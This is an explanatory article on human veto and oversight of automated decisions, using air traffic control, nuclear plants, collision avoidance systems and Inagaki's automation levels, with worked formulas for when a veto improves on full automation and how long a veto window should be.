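The National Research Council had made a similar recommendation, especially for systems that suggest a single option. It wanted the controller to carry out the suggestion by hand or by voice, because this would encourage the controller to review it. A controller who has to say "descend 2,000 feet" over the radio has at least gone through the instruction once. The Council applied the same idea to the cockpit. If a data-link message directly affected the control of the aircraft, the pilot should have to actively choose to load it into the flight management system.

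If the computer proposes a hundred manoeuvres and four are wrong, a controller using deliberate acts has to carry out the ninety-six good ones, while a controller with a veto only has to press a key four times. But the controller with a veto still has to check all hundred proposals to find the four bad ones, and nothing in the veto forces that check. The deliberate act requires at least some checking, though it also slows down every good instruction and creates new chances for error, such as mistyping an altitude.

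A designer can't combine the benefits of Level 6 with those of a deliberate act by the controller. If the controller has to send each instruction, the computer no longer acts by default. The paper's safeguard for risky decisions therefore moves the design from the veto level back towards Levels 4 and 5.

It is less certain how reliably a person will catch a problem before the automation acts. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked thirty Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflicts and gave the automation the consent it needed to proceed. They did worse under time pressure. They were especially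 poor at detecting conflicts in how the automation carried out an instruction, most of all when it did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. The system needed consent from all the pilots before acting, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught more or fewer conflicts with a veto. It does show that requiring consent can fail to catch errors when people don't know what they are consenting to.

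Making the act more laborious might not help. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, suggested that loading a changed route automatically could reduce pilots' mental work and let them concentrate on what the change meant for the flight. A pilot busy typing waypoints may have little attention left to judge whether the route is good. They also found signs that readback, in which the pilot repeats an instruction aloud, was valuable, but their sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

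Readback may be a reasonable compromise, since it takes a few seconds and still makes the person go through the content. But it can draw attention only to what the instruction contains. Saying "descend 2,000 feet" might help a controller notice that the number is wrong, but it would not reveal a third aircraft below that the display had left out.

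## How much can a veto improve on full automation?

A veto improves on full automation by stopping wrong actions. But the human will sometimes block a right action, and every action has to wait for the veto window to close. A short formula shows when the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

### The gain per decision

Suppose that a fraction p of the computer's chosen actions are wrong, and that each one causes a loss L if it runs. A computer that acts at once then loses p × L per decision on average. A human with a veto stops a fraction d of the wrong actions (the detection rate), but also blocks a fraction f of the right ones (the false-veto rate), each at a loss of M. The wait costs W per decision, which covers both the delay and the human's attention. The gain over immediate execution is therefore:

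gain = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − W

The formula is based on the assumption that no harm results once someone has vetoed a wrong action. This is optimistic for the two converging aircraft, which are still converging after the veto.

For illustration, suppose that p = 0.02, L = 1,000, M = 50, W = 1 and f = 0.05, and that one human catches 70% of the wrong actions while another catches 10%.

| Over 1,000 decisions | d = 0.7 | d = 0.1 |
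|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped, out of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Loss avoided | 14,000 | 2,000 |
| Right actions blocked, out of 980 | 49 | 49 |
| Loss from blocking them | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Cost of waiting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net gain | 10,550 | −1,450 |
| Net gain per decision | 10.55 | −1.45 |

The costs are 3.45 per decision in both columns, and catching every error would save 20, so the veto breaks even when d is 3.45/20, or about 0.17. Below that, acting at once would be better. Even a perfect human, who stopped every wrong action and no right ones, would gain only 19, because the computer's errors cost 20 per decision.

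In the successful case, the veto helps overall even though 49 of the 63 vetoes are mistakes, because a wrong action does twenty times as much harm as a blocked right one. An auditor who looked only at the vetoes might miss this and decide that the controller was a nuisance. If M were 300 instead of 50, the same controller would do more harm than good.

Vetoes unrelated to error make matters worse. If the human is equally likely to veto a wrong action and a right one, then d = f, and with these figures the gain is −29f − 1. A controller who vetoes one proposal in twenty at random loses 2.45 per decision, compared with 1, from the wait alone, for a controller who never vetoes. Random vetoes could help only if the computer's average action did more harm than blocking it would, and in that case the computer should not be used.

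If waiting caused no loss, the veto would improve on full automation whenever d/f was greater than (1 − p)M/(pL), which is 2.45 here. The same ratio appears in signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Douer and Meyer (2018) use it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* to set the best threshold for a yes-or-no decision. For a veto, this means the controller should object when the evidence is at least 2.45 times as likely to appear with a wrong proposal as with a right one. Since wrong proposals are rare, the controller should object once the chance of an error reaches about 5%, though most people would probably want to be much surer than that before overruling a computer.

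L is an average, so it can hide large differences between errors. Suppose that nineteen of the twenty wrong actions cost 100 each and the last costs 18,100. The average is still 1,000, but a controller who catches fourteen of the smaller errors saves only 1,400, which does not cover the costs. A designer therefore needs to know which errors people catch as well as how many.

Research on whether people can tell good automated advice from bad has produced mixed results, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is pessimistic. It cites London police, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges, who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so inflated detention rates. The police example suggests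 a low d, and the judges' overrides may reflect a high f. By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a recommendation when the risk score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. That is evidence that d can exceed f, but for a veto to improve on full automation, d must exceed f by a margin that depends on the stakes. None of these cases involved a computer that acted when a countdown ran out.

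### Noticing, recognising and stopping

To stop a wrong action, the human has to notice the proposal, recognise that it is wrong and stop it in time. The detection rate is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier steps. A controller who succeeds nine times in ten at each step stops 73% of errors. One who succeeds half the time at each step stops 12.5%, which is below the break-even point in the example. All three chances depend on the length of the window.

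In 1976, Curry and Gai similarly divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it, according to a review from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. A veto requires less, because the controller does not need to have a better manoeuvre ready.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as a signal detection task. People look for cues that something is wrong, and the cues have to be accessible, observable and timely. Even a capable person can miss a cue if the interface is poor or the cue appears too briefly. People can also miss a clearly visible cue through inattention, low motivation or poor training.

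False vetoes involve the same steps, except that the human misjudges a right proposal. If the human is equally likely to notice right and wrong proposals, and equally able to stop them, the gain becomes:

gain = n·s·(p·r·L − (1 − p)·m·M) − W

Here n is the chance of noticing a proposal and s is the chance of stopping it in time after deciding to object. The chance of judging a proposal to be wrong is r if it is wrong and m if it is right. A louder alert raises n and a better button raises s, but either change increases good and bad vetoes in the same proportion. If r is 0.2 and m is 0.1, the controller is twice as likely to object to a wrong proposal as to a right one. The bracket is still negative (4 − 4.9), so making it easier to veto makes the results worse unless the controller's judgement also improves.

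### Six conditions for a useful veto

The formula and the three steps lead to six conditions.

| Condition | What it affects | How it could fail for the two aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that arrives | Noticing | The proposal appears on a screen the controller isn't watching |
| Information the computer did not already use | Recognising | The display omits the same third aircraft that the computer overlooked |
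| Competence | Recognising | The controller is out of practice and can't tell whether the descent is safe |
| A control that works | Stopping | The veto reaches the transmitter after the instruction has gone |
| Authority to use it without penalty | Stopping | Managers hold every delay against the controller |
| A safe state after a veto | Loss avoided | The aircraft keep converging and nobody has another plan |

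If the notice never arrives or the control never works, d is zero and the system is full automation with a delay. The condition on information is less strict, because a person with exactly the same data as the computer might still spot a flaw in its choice. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a human and an automated monitor, each watching a channel whose noise is partly correlated with the other's. The more closely the two channels agree, the more often misleading signals will cause both monitors to err at once. A controller who has heard a pilot report turbulence, for example, has information that the computer lacks.

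Designers usually set an automated monitor's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone, but the same analysis shows that this setting does not give the best performance for the monitor and human together. Similarly, the most accurate computer in a veto system may not work best with a particular controller, and testing the two separately could miss this.

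Competence is hard to maintain when the computer does most of the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases that are known to be wrong. These cases also let an organisation estimate d without waiting for real errors, though the estimate will be too high if people are more alert in training than in routine work.

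*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career in a workplace that measures throughput. In the example, more than three-quarters of the successful controller's vetoes are mistakes, so an employer who punished mistaken vetoes would punish the controller for most vetoes, even though the safeguard is working. The controller would learn to object only when certain, and d would fall. Douer and Meyer describe a related problem, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives someone a role but not the authority needed to carry it out.

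An overseer could have all of this and still not bother to look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which an overseer's effectiveness depends on four things. Two of them, causal power (the ability to change what the system does) and epistemic access (an adequate understanding of the system), overlap with the conditions in the table. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the person's willingness and ability to keep doing the job attentively, which in the formula mostly affects the chance of noticing.

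Even with a perfect overseer, the benefit of a correct veto depends on the safe state. If the aftermath of the veto causes a loss of R, the veto saves L − R instead of L. With d = 0.7, the gain in the example disappears once R reaches about 754, roughly three-quarters of the loss L that the veto prevents. If R is greater than L, vetoing a wrong action does more damage than letting it run.

### Two ways to measure the human's part

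The gain formula is similar to the method in Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The better choice is the one with the higher expected value, which is calculated from the prior probability of a failure, the chance that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones.

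Choosing between a human and a computer is different from deciding whether the human should check the computer. Suppose a controller working alone would choose badly in ten conflicts out of a hundred, and the computer in two. The computer chooses better, but the controller may still be a useful check, because recognising a bad descent is a different task from devising a good one. Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that their method could also compare modes of automation, and the gain formula compares the veto level with full automation.

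These calculations depend on what the analyst counts. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argued that qualitative discussion alone could not settle whether the human or the computer should have final authority. He described a simulated nuclear plant emergency in which an operator and a computer had to shut off the coolant flow through a pipe. Of Levels 5, 6 and 7, Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, but Level 7 had the lowest mental workload for the operator. Workload is part of W in the gain formula, so someone has to decide how much extra effort a minute saved is worth.

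Douer and Meyer measure how much the human contributes to what the system does. They call this causal responsibility, to distinguish it from legal or moral responsibility. Let Y be the computer's choice and Z the action that the system finally takes. In their main example, the human's share is:

responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the system's action for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after that person learns what the computer chose. The human's share is 0 if the computer's choice fully determines the system's action, and 1 if it gives no information about that action.

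Suppose a computer proposes to act in half of all cases and to do nothing in the other half, and a human can veto the actions. If the human vetoes one proposed action in ten, the human's share is about 24%. If the human vetoes one in a hundred, it is about 4%, and with no vetoes it is zero.

These shares would be the same if the human chose the vetoes at random, because the measure ignores which actions were wrong. A controller who did this would have real influence but make the results worse. Expected value measures the quality of the results but doesn't directly show how much of the decision was the human's. A veto has to be judged by both measures, because people can improve the system's actions only by influencing them, and that influence has to make the results better.

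Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a simplified autonomous weapon. A computer classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and a human with separate information decides whether to engage. They assumed that the human is perfectly rational, shares the designers' priorities and knows how good the computer is. They varied the sensitivity of the human and the computer, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects.

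When the human and the computer were equally sensitive, the human's share was 40–60% if both were good and 60–80% if both were poor. It fell below 20% when the computer was more than twice as sensitive as the human, and close to zero when the computer was more than three times as sensitive.

They also modelled both approval and veto, and found that the two can give the human exactly the same share. In both cases the human decides whether to engage, and the only difference is whether carrying out that decision requires action or silence. This result follows from leaving time out of the model. The modelled human always reaches a decision, so the system's default never matters. Real controllers sometimes run out of time, and then the default determines the outcome.

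Douer and Meyer called the model an initial step. It assumes that the human and the computer have fixed abilities and that the human acts rationally, which is a best case. Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what people did in two laboratory experiments (*Theoretical, measured, and subjective responsibility in aided decision making*). Saad and Meyer later developed a version for situations that change over time (*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*).

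### Why a more accurate computer leaves less to add

A more accurate computer leaves fewer errors to catch, and it also makes each suspicion less likely to be right. In the example, where the computer is wrong once in fifty decisions, a veto is justified when the evidence is at least 2.45 times as likely with a wrong proposal as with a right one. That threshold rises to about 25 if the computer is wrong once in five hundred decisions, and to about 250 if it is wrong once in five thousand. A hint of trouble that would justify a veto at the first error rate is almost certainly a false alarm at the lower ones, however careful the controller is.

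When the controller with d = 0.7 and f = 0.05 supervises the computer that errs once in five hundred decisions, the vetoes save 1.4 per decision and cost about 3.5, for a net loss of 2.1. Even catching every error would save only 2 per decision, which is less than the vetoes cost. For this controller, vetoing does more harm than good once the computer errs less than about once in two hundred decisions.

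The controller could adapt by vetoing only on strong evidence. If their ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones stays the same and follows the bell curves that Douer and Meyer use, they can at best catch about a third of the wrong actions while blocking about one right action in two hundred. This gains roughly 0.4 per decision, but the wait loses 1. The veto is therefore worse than full automation even with a diligent controller who sets the threshold well.

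In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer and colleagues (2019) apply the responsibility measure to a common fault in a dairy factory. The automation was so much more capable than the operator that the best policy was to comply with it every time, so the operator added nothing and had zero causal responsibility. This was one fault in one factory, and an operator might still contribute when something unusual happens.

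Douer and Meyer expected that as technology improves, more people will end up in roles where they contribute very little. They warned that these people may lose motivation, or may interfere more than necessary in order to feel involved. The first would lower d and the second would raise f, so a veto that was only slightly better than full automation could become worse than it.

But a person can still be useful alongside a more accurate computer, because the computer's remaining errors may be the ones a person is best placed to catch. For example, a pilot may report turbulence by voice over a radio that the computer has no access to. Douer and Meyer likewise found that humans have a significant share only when they add something, such as an independent source of information or a better way of choosing.

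The human's share of responsibility can also rise because the human and the designers disagree about what matters. In the weapon example, a human paired with a computer three times as sensitive normally had less than 10% of the responsibility. The share rose to 40–50% when the human's threshold for engaging was more than ten times higher or lower than the computer's. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose priorities are right. If the designers have undervalued civilian lives, a human who keeps objecting is correcting the system, though a calculation using the designers' values for L and M would count many of those objections as false vetoes.

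The cost of each error matters as much as the error rate. If the computer errs once in five thousand decisions but each error costs 100,000, the errors cost 20 per decision, as they did at the start. A controller with d = 0.7 would again gain about 10.5, but would have to catch seven in ten wrong proposals when only about one proposal in five thousand is wrong.

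## How long must the veto window be?

The detection rate depends on the length of the veto window as well as on the controller's judgement. The window has to give the person enough time to respond, but it must end while the action is still useful.

Engineers who plan for human intervention estimate the time available to act separately from the time a person needs. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains how this works at nuclear sites. Engineers model the fault and the plant's response to find the time available. To find the time required, they analyse the task, simulate it or watch people do it. The site's operator then has to show that the time required fits inside the time available with a margin, since both figures are uncertain.

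### Time available and time required

In the example of the two converging aircraft, the computer detects the conflict five minutes ahead. If the pilot takes 40 seconds to read the instruction and begin the descent, then 80 seconds to lose 2,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute, the instruction must go out within three minutes for the descent to finish in time. A controller who vetoes it also needs perhaps a minute to find and send a different one, so the veto must come within two minutes. The designer chose a thirty-second countdown but could have made it two minutes.

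The time required has five parts. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Part | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The controller sees or hears the notice | 3 |
| Regaining the picture | The controller recalls where the aircraft are and what they are doing | 10 |
| Judging | The controller decides whether the descent is safe | 12 |
| Acting | The controller finds and presses the veto key | 2 |
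| System delay | The veto travels to the transmitter | 2 |

These add up to 29 seconds, which leaves one second of the countdown.

Regaining the picture probably varies the most. It takes almost no time if the controller was already watching these two aircraft, but it could take longer than everything else combined if the controller was busy at the far side of the sector. ONR expects estimates for nuclear operators to include this initial period, when people finish what they were doing, make sense of the situation and work through possibly many alarms. The system delay depends only on the equipment, so training can't shorten it.

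### Why the average response time misleads

Suppose the median response to a simpler notice takes 8 seconds, and response times follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.6. The logarithms of the times then form a bell curve, so most responses are fairly quick but a few are very slow. About 22% of responses finish within 5 seconds, 64% within 10 and 94% within 20.

The slow responses raise the mean to 9.6 seconds. A window of that length would still cut off 38% of responses. To include 99% of all responses, the window would have to last about 32 seconds.

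Response times logged in ordinary operation can also mislead, because if the computer is wrong once in fifty proposals, forty-nine of every fifty logged times are for correct ones. Objecting to a wrong proposal may well take longer, because the controller has to find the flaw and become confident enough to overrule the computer. Subtle errors are likely to take longest, so a short window cuts off objections to them first. Designers can check how long objections take by planting known errors in a simulation and timing the responses.

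For its main safety analysis, ONR wants a conservative estimate of how long operators need that allows for the effect of a sudden event on them. It also recommends checking whether a small delay could lead to a "cliff edge", where the outcome suddenly becomes much worse. A veto deadline always has such an edge, because a veto that would have stopped the whole action has no effect if it arrives half a second late.

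### Balancing detection against delay

As the window gets longer, the detection rate rises by less and less while the loss from waiting keeps growing. Take the controller from the earlier gain calculation whose vetoes would be worth 11.55 per decision with no deadline, after subtracting the harm from false vetoes. Suppose all its vetoes, right or wrong, follow the distribution above, and each second of waiting reduces the gain by 0.1.

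| Window | Vetoes made in time | Value of those vetoes | Cost of waiting | Net gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 22% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 seconds | 64% | 7.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 20 seconds | 94% | 10.8 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| 30 seconds | 99% | 11.4 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 60 seconds | Nearly all | 11.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The best window lasts about 21 seconds, the point at which the harm from waiting one more second equals the benefit of the extra vetoes. The window doesn't have to be exactly this long, but with these numbers it is better to err on the long side, because a window ten seconds too long loses about 0.5 per decision, compared with about 1.8 for one ten seconds too short.

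If each second of waiting loses 0.5 instead, the best window shrinks to about 12 seconds and the gain to 2.7. Above roughly 0.75 per second, the loss from waiting outweighs the benefit of any window, so the computer should act at once.

The harm from waiting doesn't always rise steadily. For the two aircraft, it may be close to zero for two minutes and then rise steeply as the room for another plan runs out. In that case the designer can give the controller most of the time available, less a margin for error.

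### Several windows at once

A window long enough for one proposal may be too short when several arrive close together. If the computer makes six proposals a minute and the controller needs 12 seconds to review each, a minute's proposals take 72 seconds to review. The computer therefore carries out at least one in six without review, even if the controller does nothing else.

If proposals arrive faster than the controller can review them, a longer window only delays the first missed deadline. Suppose a proposal arrives every ten seconds and takes twelve seconds to review. The controller falls two seconds further behind with each one. With thirty-second windows, the eleventh proposal is the first whose window closes before the review is complete. With sixty-second windows, it is the twenty-sixth, which arrives two and a half minutes after the eleventh.

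After this point, the order in which the controller reviews proposals matters more than the length of the window. A controller who takes every proposal in turn, and drops each one when its time runs out, has only ten seconds for a twelve-second review and never finishes another. Deliberately skipping one proposal in six would leave time to review the other five. Asking a controller to do this is uncomfortable, but the computer could help by marking the proposals where an error would do the least harm.

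A veto window can also close before the operator finishes the review when the average workload is light. If three proposals arrive together, each with a twenty-second window and an eight-second review, an operator who reviews them one at a time will finish the third four seconds too late, even if nothing else arrives for the rest of the minute.

A designer could delay each countdown until the controller opens the notice. No countdown would then end before the controller had opened the notice, but a proposal left unopened would never be carried out. The system would be waiting for a human to act, much as it does at the approval level.

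### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

ONR expects a nuclear plant's safety systems to work for about 30 minutes before anyone has to intervene. If a fault develops faster than that, the protection should start automatically. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association uses the same figure for reactors but counts from the event that starts the trouble, whereas ONR counts from when the operators get an indication of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes as a possible minimum for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

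The 30-minute figure is a rule for sizing automatic equipment, for example by providing enough cooling water that nobody has to add more early on. ONR says the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of the time operators need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for each event and each plant. The rule is based on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding what has happened.

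Thirty minutes is only a minimum. If the analysis shows that operators need forty minutes to diagnose a fault and plan a response, the safety case has to allow forty. Once they have understood the event, the minimum doesn't apply again to later tasks, but the plant still has to allow enough time for each.

During these 30 minutes, ONR's approach is close to the opposite of a veto. Operators may start a safety system early or try to rescue one that has failed, but they should not be able to disable or weaken one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. A veto would let them block a correct action just after learning of a problem, when ONR thinks they are most likely to be wrong.

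ONR accepts shorter times for people who are already engaged in a simple task. Its example is a crane driver, who controls the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults and always makes the same safe response, stopping the crane. On chemical plants at nuclear sites, operators may respond to a fault simply by making the process safe and leaving, and ONR accepts that this may take less than 30 minutes if analysis supports the claim. When a control-room operator must act early, ONR wants unambiguous alarms prominent enough to notice in time, simple actions, feedback on whether the actions worked, and regular training.

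In the United States, the relevant standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. It sets criteria and methods for calculating, validating and documenting the time requirements for manual actions. An earlier edition gave minimum intervals that a plant's design had to provide before its safety analysis could rely on an operator's action. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, these intervals were not meant as a basis for actual operator times in procedures or training.

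### Five seconds in a cockpit

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives the expected response times in *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). Pilots have to respond to the first advisory within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. If the system then reverses the advisory or calls for a faster climb or descent, they have 2.5 seconds and must manoeuvre harder.

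A pilot in level flight who takes the full 5 seconds to respond needs about 3 more to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The advisory normally comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves them some time to move apart.

The pilot can respond in 5 seconds partly because a separate traffic advisory has usually already prompted the crew to look for the other aircraft and be ready. According to the thresholds in the FAA's table, this advisory comes about 10 to 15 seconds earlier. It may not come at all, mainly when the two aircraft are closing quickly in altitude.

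The pilot also doesn't have to work out whether the advisory is right. The FAA asks for "an instinctive, immediate reaction" and accepts that crews may have no time to tell whether an advisory is false. A person holding a veto has to judge whether the computer is right, so five seconds is a poor guide to how long a veto window should be, except perhaps as an estimate of the time needed to notice a warning and press a key.

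Many pilots don't appear to meet even this standard. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) describes a study of 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data, all long enough to give the pilot a chance to respond. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reported that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, reported that they manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Compliance was markedly better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

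These results may make pilots look slower than they are. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that 64% of the advisories were instructions to level off, which typically go to aircraft climbing fast towards their assigned altitude. Levelling off from 3,000 feet per minute at the expected acceleration takes about 6 seconds after the 5 seconds allowed for reacting, so a pilot who met the standard exactly would still be climbing after 8 seconds. The stricter of the two scoring methods described by IATA and EUROCONTROL gives no credit for a partly completed change.

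The improvement at 12 seconds is also hard to interpret. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed advisories lasting at least 8, 12 and 16 seconds separately. The longer advisories may have come from different kinds of encounter, so the improvement doesn't show how many slow pilots caught up. Even so, the study is a good reason to treat 5 seconds as the response the system needs from pilots rather than a measurement of how they respond, since many may not meet it.

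The times differ so much largely because they assume different things about the person.

| Situation | Time allowed | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor control room | About 30 minutes before action is necessary | Surprised, possibly under stress, and still has to diagnose the fault |
| Crane | Less than 30 minutes, with no set figure | Already in control, with one simple response that is always safe |
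| First collision advisory | 5 seconds to respond | At the controls, trained, usually forewarned, and told what to do |
| Stronger or reversed advisory | 2.5 seconds to respond | Already responding to the first advisory |

A controller with a veto may be more like the reactor operator than the pilot, because the notice can come as a surprise and the controller has to decide whether to trust it. But the controller has only one proposal to judge, so this doesn't mean the window should last half an hour. The right length has to come from tests in which people are as busy and have as little warning as in practice.

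### Fixed and adaptive windows

The NASA scale doesn't specify how context should determine the length of an adaptive veto window. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system now in wide use, offers one approach. It mainly counts the seconds until the two aircraft will be closest, and issues a resolution advisory 15 seconds ahead near the ground and 35 seconds ahead at cruising altitude. At close range and low closing speeds it uses a fixed distance instead, because two aircraft flying almost side by side may be minutes from meeting on their present paths but only seconds away if one turns.

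A newer system, ACAS Xa, estimates the risk of collision and omits many advisories when the risk is low. According to the FAA, it issues fewer advisories with equivalent protection. A veto system could likewise send notices only for proposals that carry a real risk, so the controller would have fewer veto windows open at once. But the computer would then have to recognise which of its own decisions were risky.

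Adapting the veto window to the time available doesn't change how much time the operator needs. *Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes older reactors whose operators had to switch over the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe burst. A larger break left them less time to act but didn't reduce the time they needed to think.

An adaptive window also relies on the computer's own estimates. If the computer wrongly estimates how fast two aircraft are closing, it may choose the wrong manoeuvre and set the wrong deadline for objecting to it. It may also fail to detect that the controller is on the telephone, so a window meant to suit the controller's workload could still be too short.

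One compromise is to adapt ONR's method, which sets a fixed minimum, extends it when the task needs longer, and includes a separate check that the plant can wait. A veto system could guarantee at least twenty seconds for every proposal, allow more for complicated ones, and always show the remaining time on the screen. If the situation can't wait for the minimum, the designer shouldn't rely on a veto for that decision.

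## What if there is too little time for a veto?

When there is too little time for a veto, a designer can still have the computer tell the human what it is about to do. In the late 1990s, Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, added a level to Sheridan's scale for this case with Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) describes level 6.5 as one at which the computer "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do".

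The new level addresses a weakness in the veto level, where the computer can't act until the countdown ends. According to *自動化レベル* (Inagaki, 2018), a Japanese-language introduction to the levels, the veto level fails whenever a delay of two or three seconds after the warning would be too long. Inagaki thinks it is safer to let the computer act at once unless people are certain to finish the necessary response within about a second.

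### Notice without a veto

A Japanese train protection system called ATS-P works at level 6.5. If a train is going too fast to stop at a red signal, the system sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brake at the same time. Similarly, some cars warn the driver while correcting the steering when they drift out of their lane.

Inagaki's *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines* (2004) shows how the levels differ when a car's sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is braking hard.

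| Level | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Warns the driver to brake, and does nothing more |
| 6 | Warns the driver to brake, and brakes itself if the driver is slow to respond |
| 6.5 | Announces that it is braking, and brakes at the same moment |
| 7 | Brakes, and reports afterwards that it has done so |

The first two designs assume there is some time to spare, and the last two assume there is none. The Level 6 design involves a veto only in a loose sense. The driver can brake before the computer does, but a driver who thinks braking would be a mistake also needs a way to stop the computer from braking.

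Notice without a veto is useful because people who don't understand what a machine is doing may respond badly to it. Researchers call this confusion an automation surprise, and it typically leaves people asking what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A driver whose car suddenly brakes might suspect a fault and press the accelerator. A driver who has just heard "braking" at least knows that the automatic system applied the brakes, and can hold the wheel steady. The notice doesn't improve the computer's choice, so the detection rate is still zero, and any benefit comes from helping people work with the action.

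Knowing what the computer is trying to do isn't always enough to stop it. In the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, which Inagaki describes, the pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then decided to land anyway. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but didn't follow the procedure for cancelling it. As he pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot pulled up harder, so each was counteracting the other.

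Levels 6.5 and 7 differ only in whether the computer notifies the person before or after it acts. This is just a rough guide to when the person understands what is happening. Inagaki gives Level 7 to an emergency braking system that displays its message only after the car has stopped, although the driver will have felt the braking long before. He also gives Level 7 to a system on the Boeing 777 and 787 that moves the rudder when an engine fails during takeoff, to stop the aircraft swinging sideways. The rudder pedals move with it, so the pilots can feel what the system is doing and in which direction, and they may well understand sooner than they would from a spoken message.

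### An engine failure near takeoff speed

Inagaki's best-known case for passing authority to a computer concerns an engine that fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilot can either abandon the takeoff or continue it, climb on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. Under the standard rule, the crew should not abandon the takeoff beyond a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the weather, the length of the runway and other factors.

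The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and begin to stop by pulling back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. A pilot deciding whether to veto the computer's action would still have to do most of this work, and an aircraft travelling at 140 knots would cover about 72 metres of runway for every second the computer waited.

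Inagaki modelled the decision in terms of the expected loss once an alert has sounded. His model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misunderstand the situation or can't decide whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which vary with the situation.

False alerts matter more than they may seem to, because the probabilities are conditional on the alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine really fails in one takeoff in 100,000 and the sensor gives a false alert in one in 400,000. False alerts are then extremely rare, but one alert in five is false, so a computer that stops the aircraft at every alert before V1 will be wrong one time in five. Suppose also that the pilot hesitates after one alert in ten and otherwise decides correctly.

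| | Well below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping unnecessarily | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of hesitating | 5 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 2 | 4 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.5 | 10 |

At low speed, a pilot who hesitates still has plenty of runway left, so the pilot should decide, having better judgement than the computer. Just below V1, a late attempt to stop could take the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the computer does better despite its false alarms. But if the pilot hesitated after fewer than one alert in twenty-five, the pilot should decide at both speeds.

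Inagaki's own analysis reached a similar result. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may be unable to decide whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. He concluded that designers should neither automate the decision fully nor always leave it to the pilot. This is more specific than the 2000 paper's exception for decisions too fast for a human, because authority over the same decision can pass from the pilot to the computer within a few seconds.

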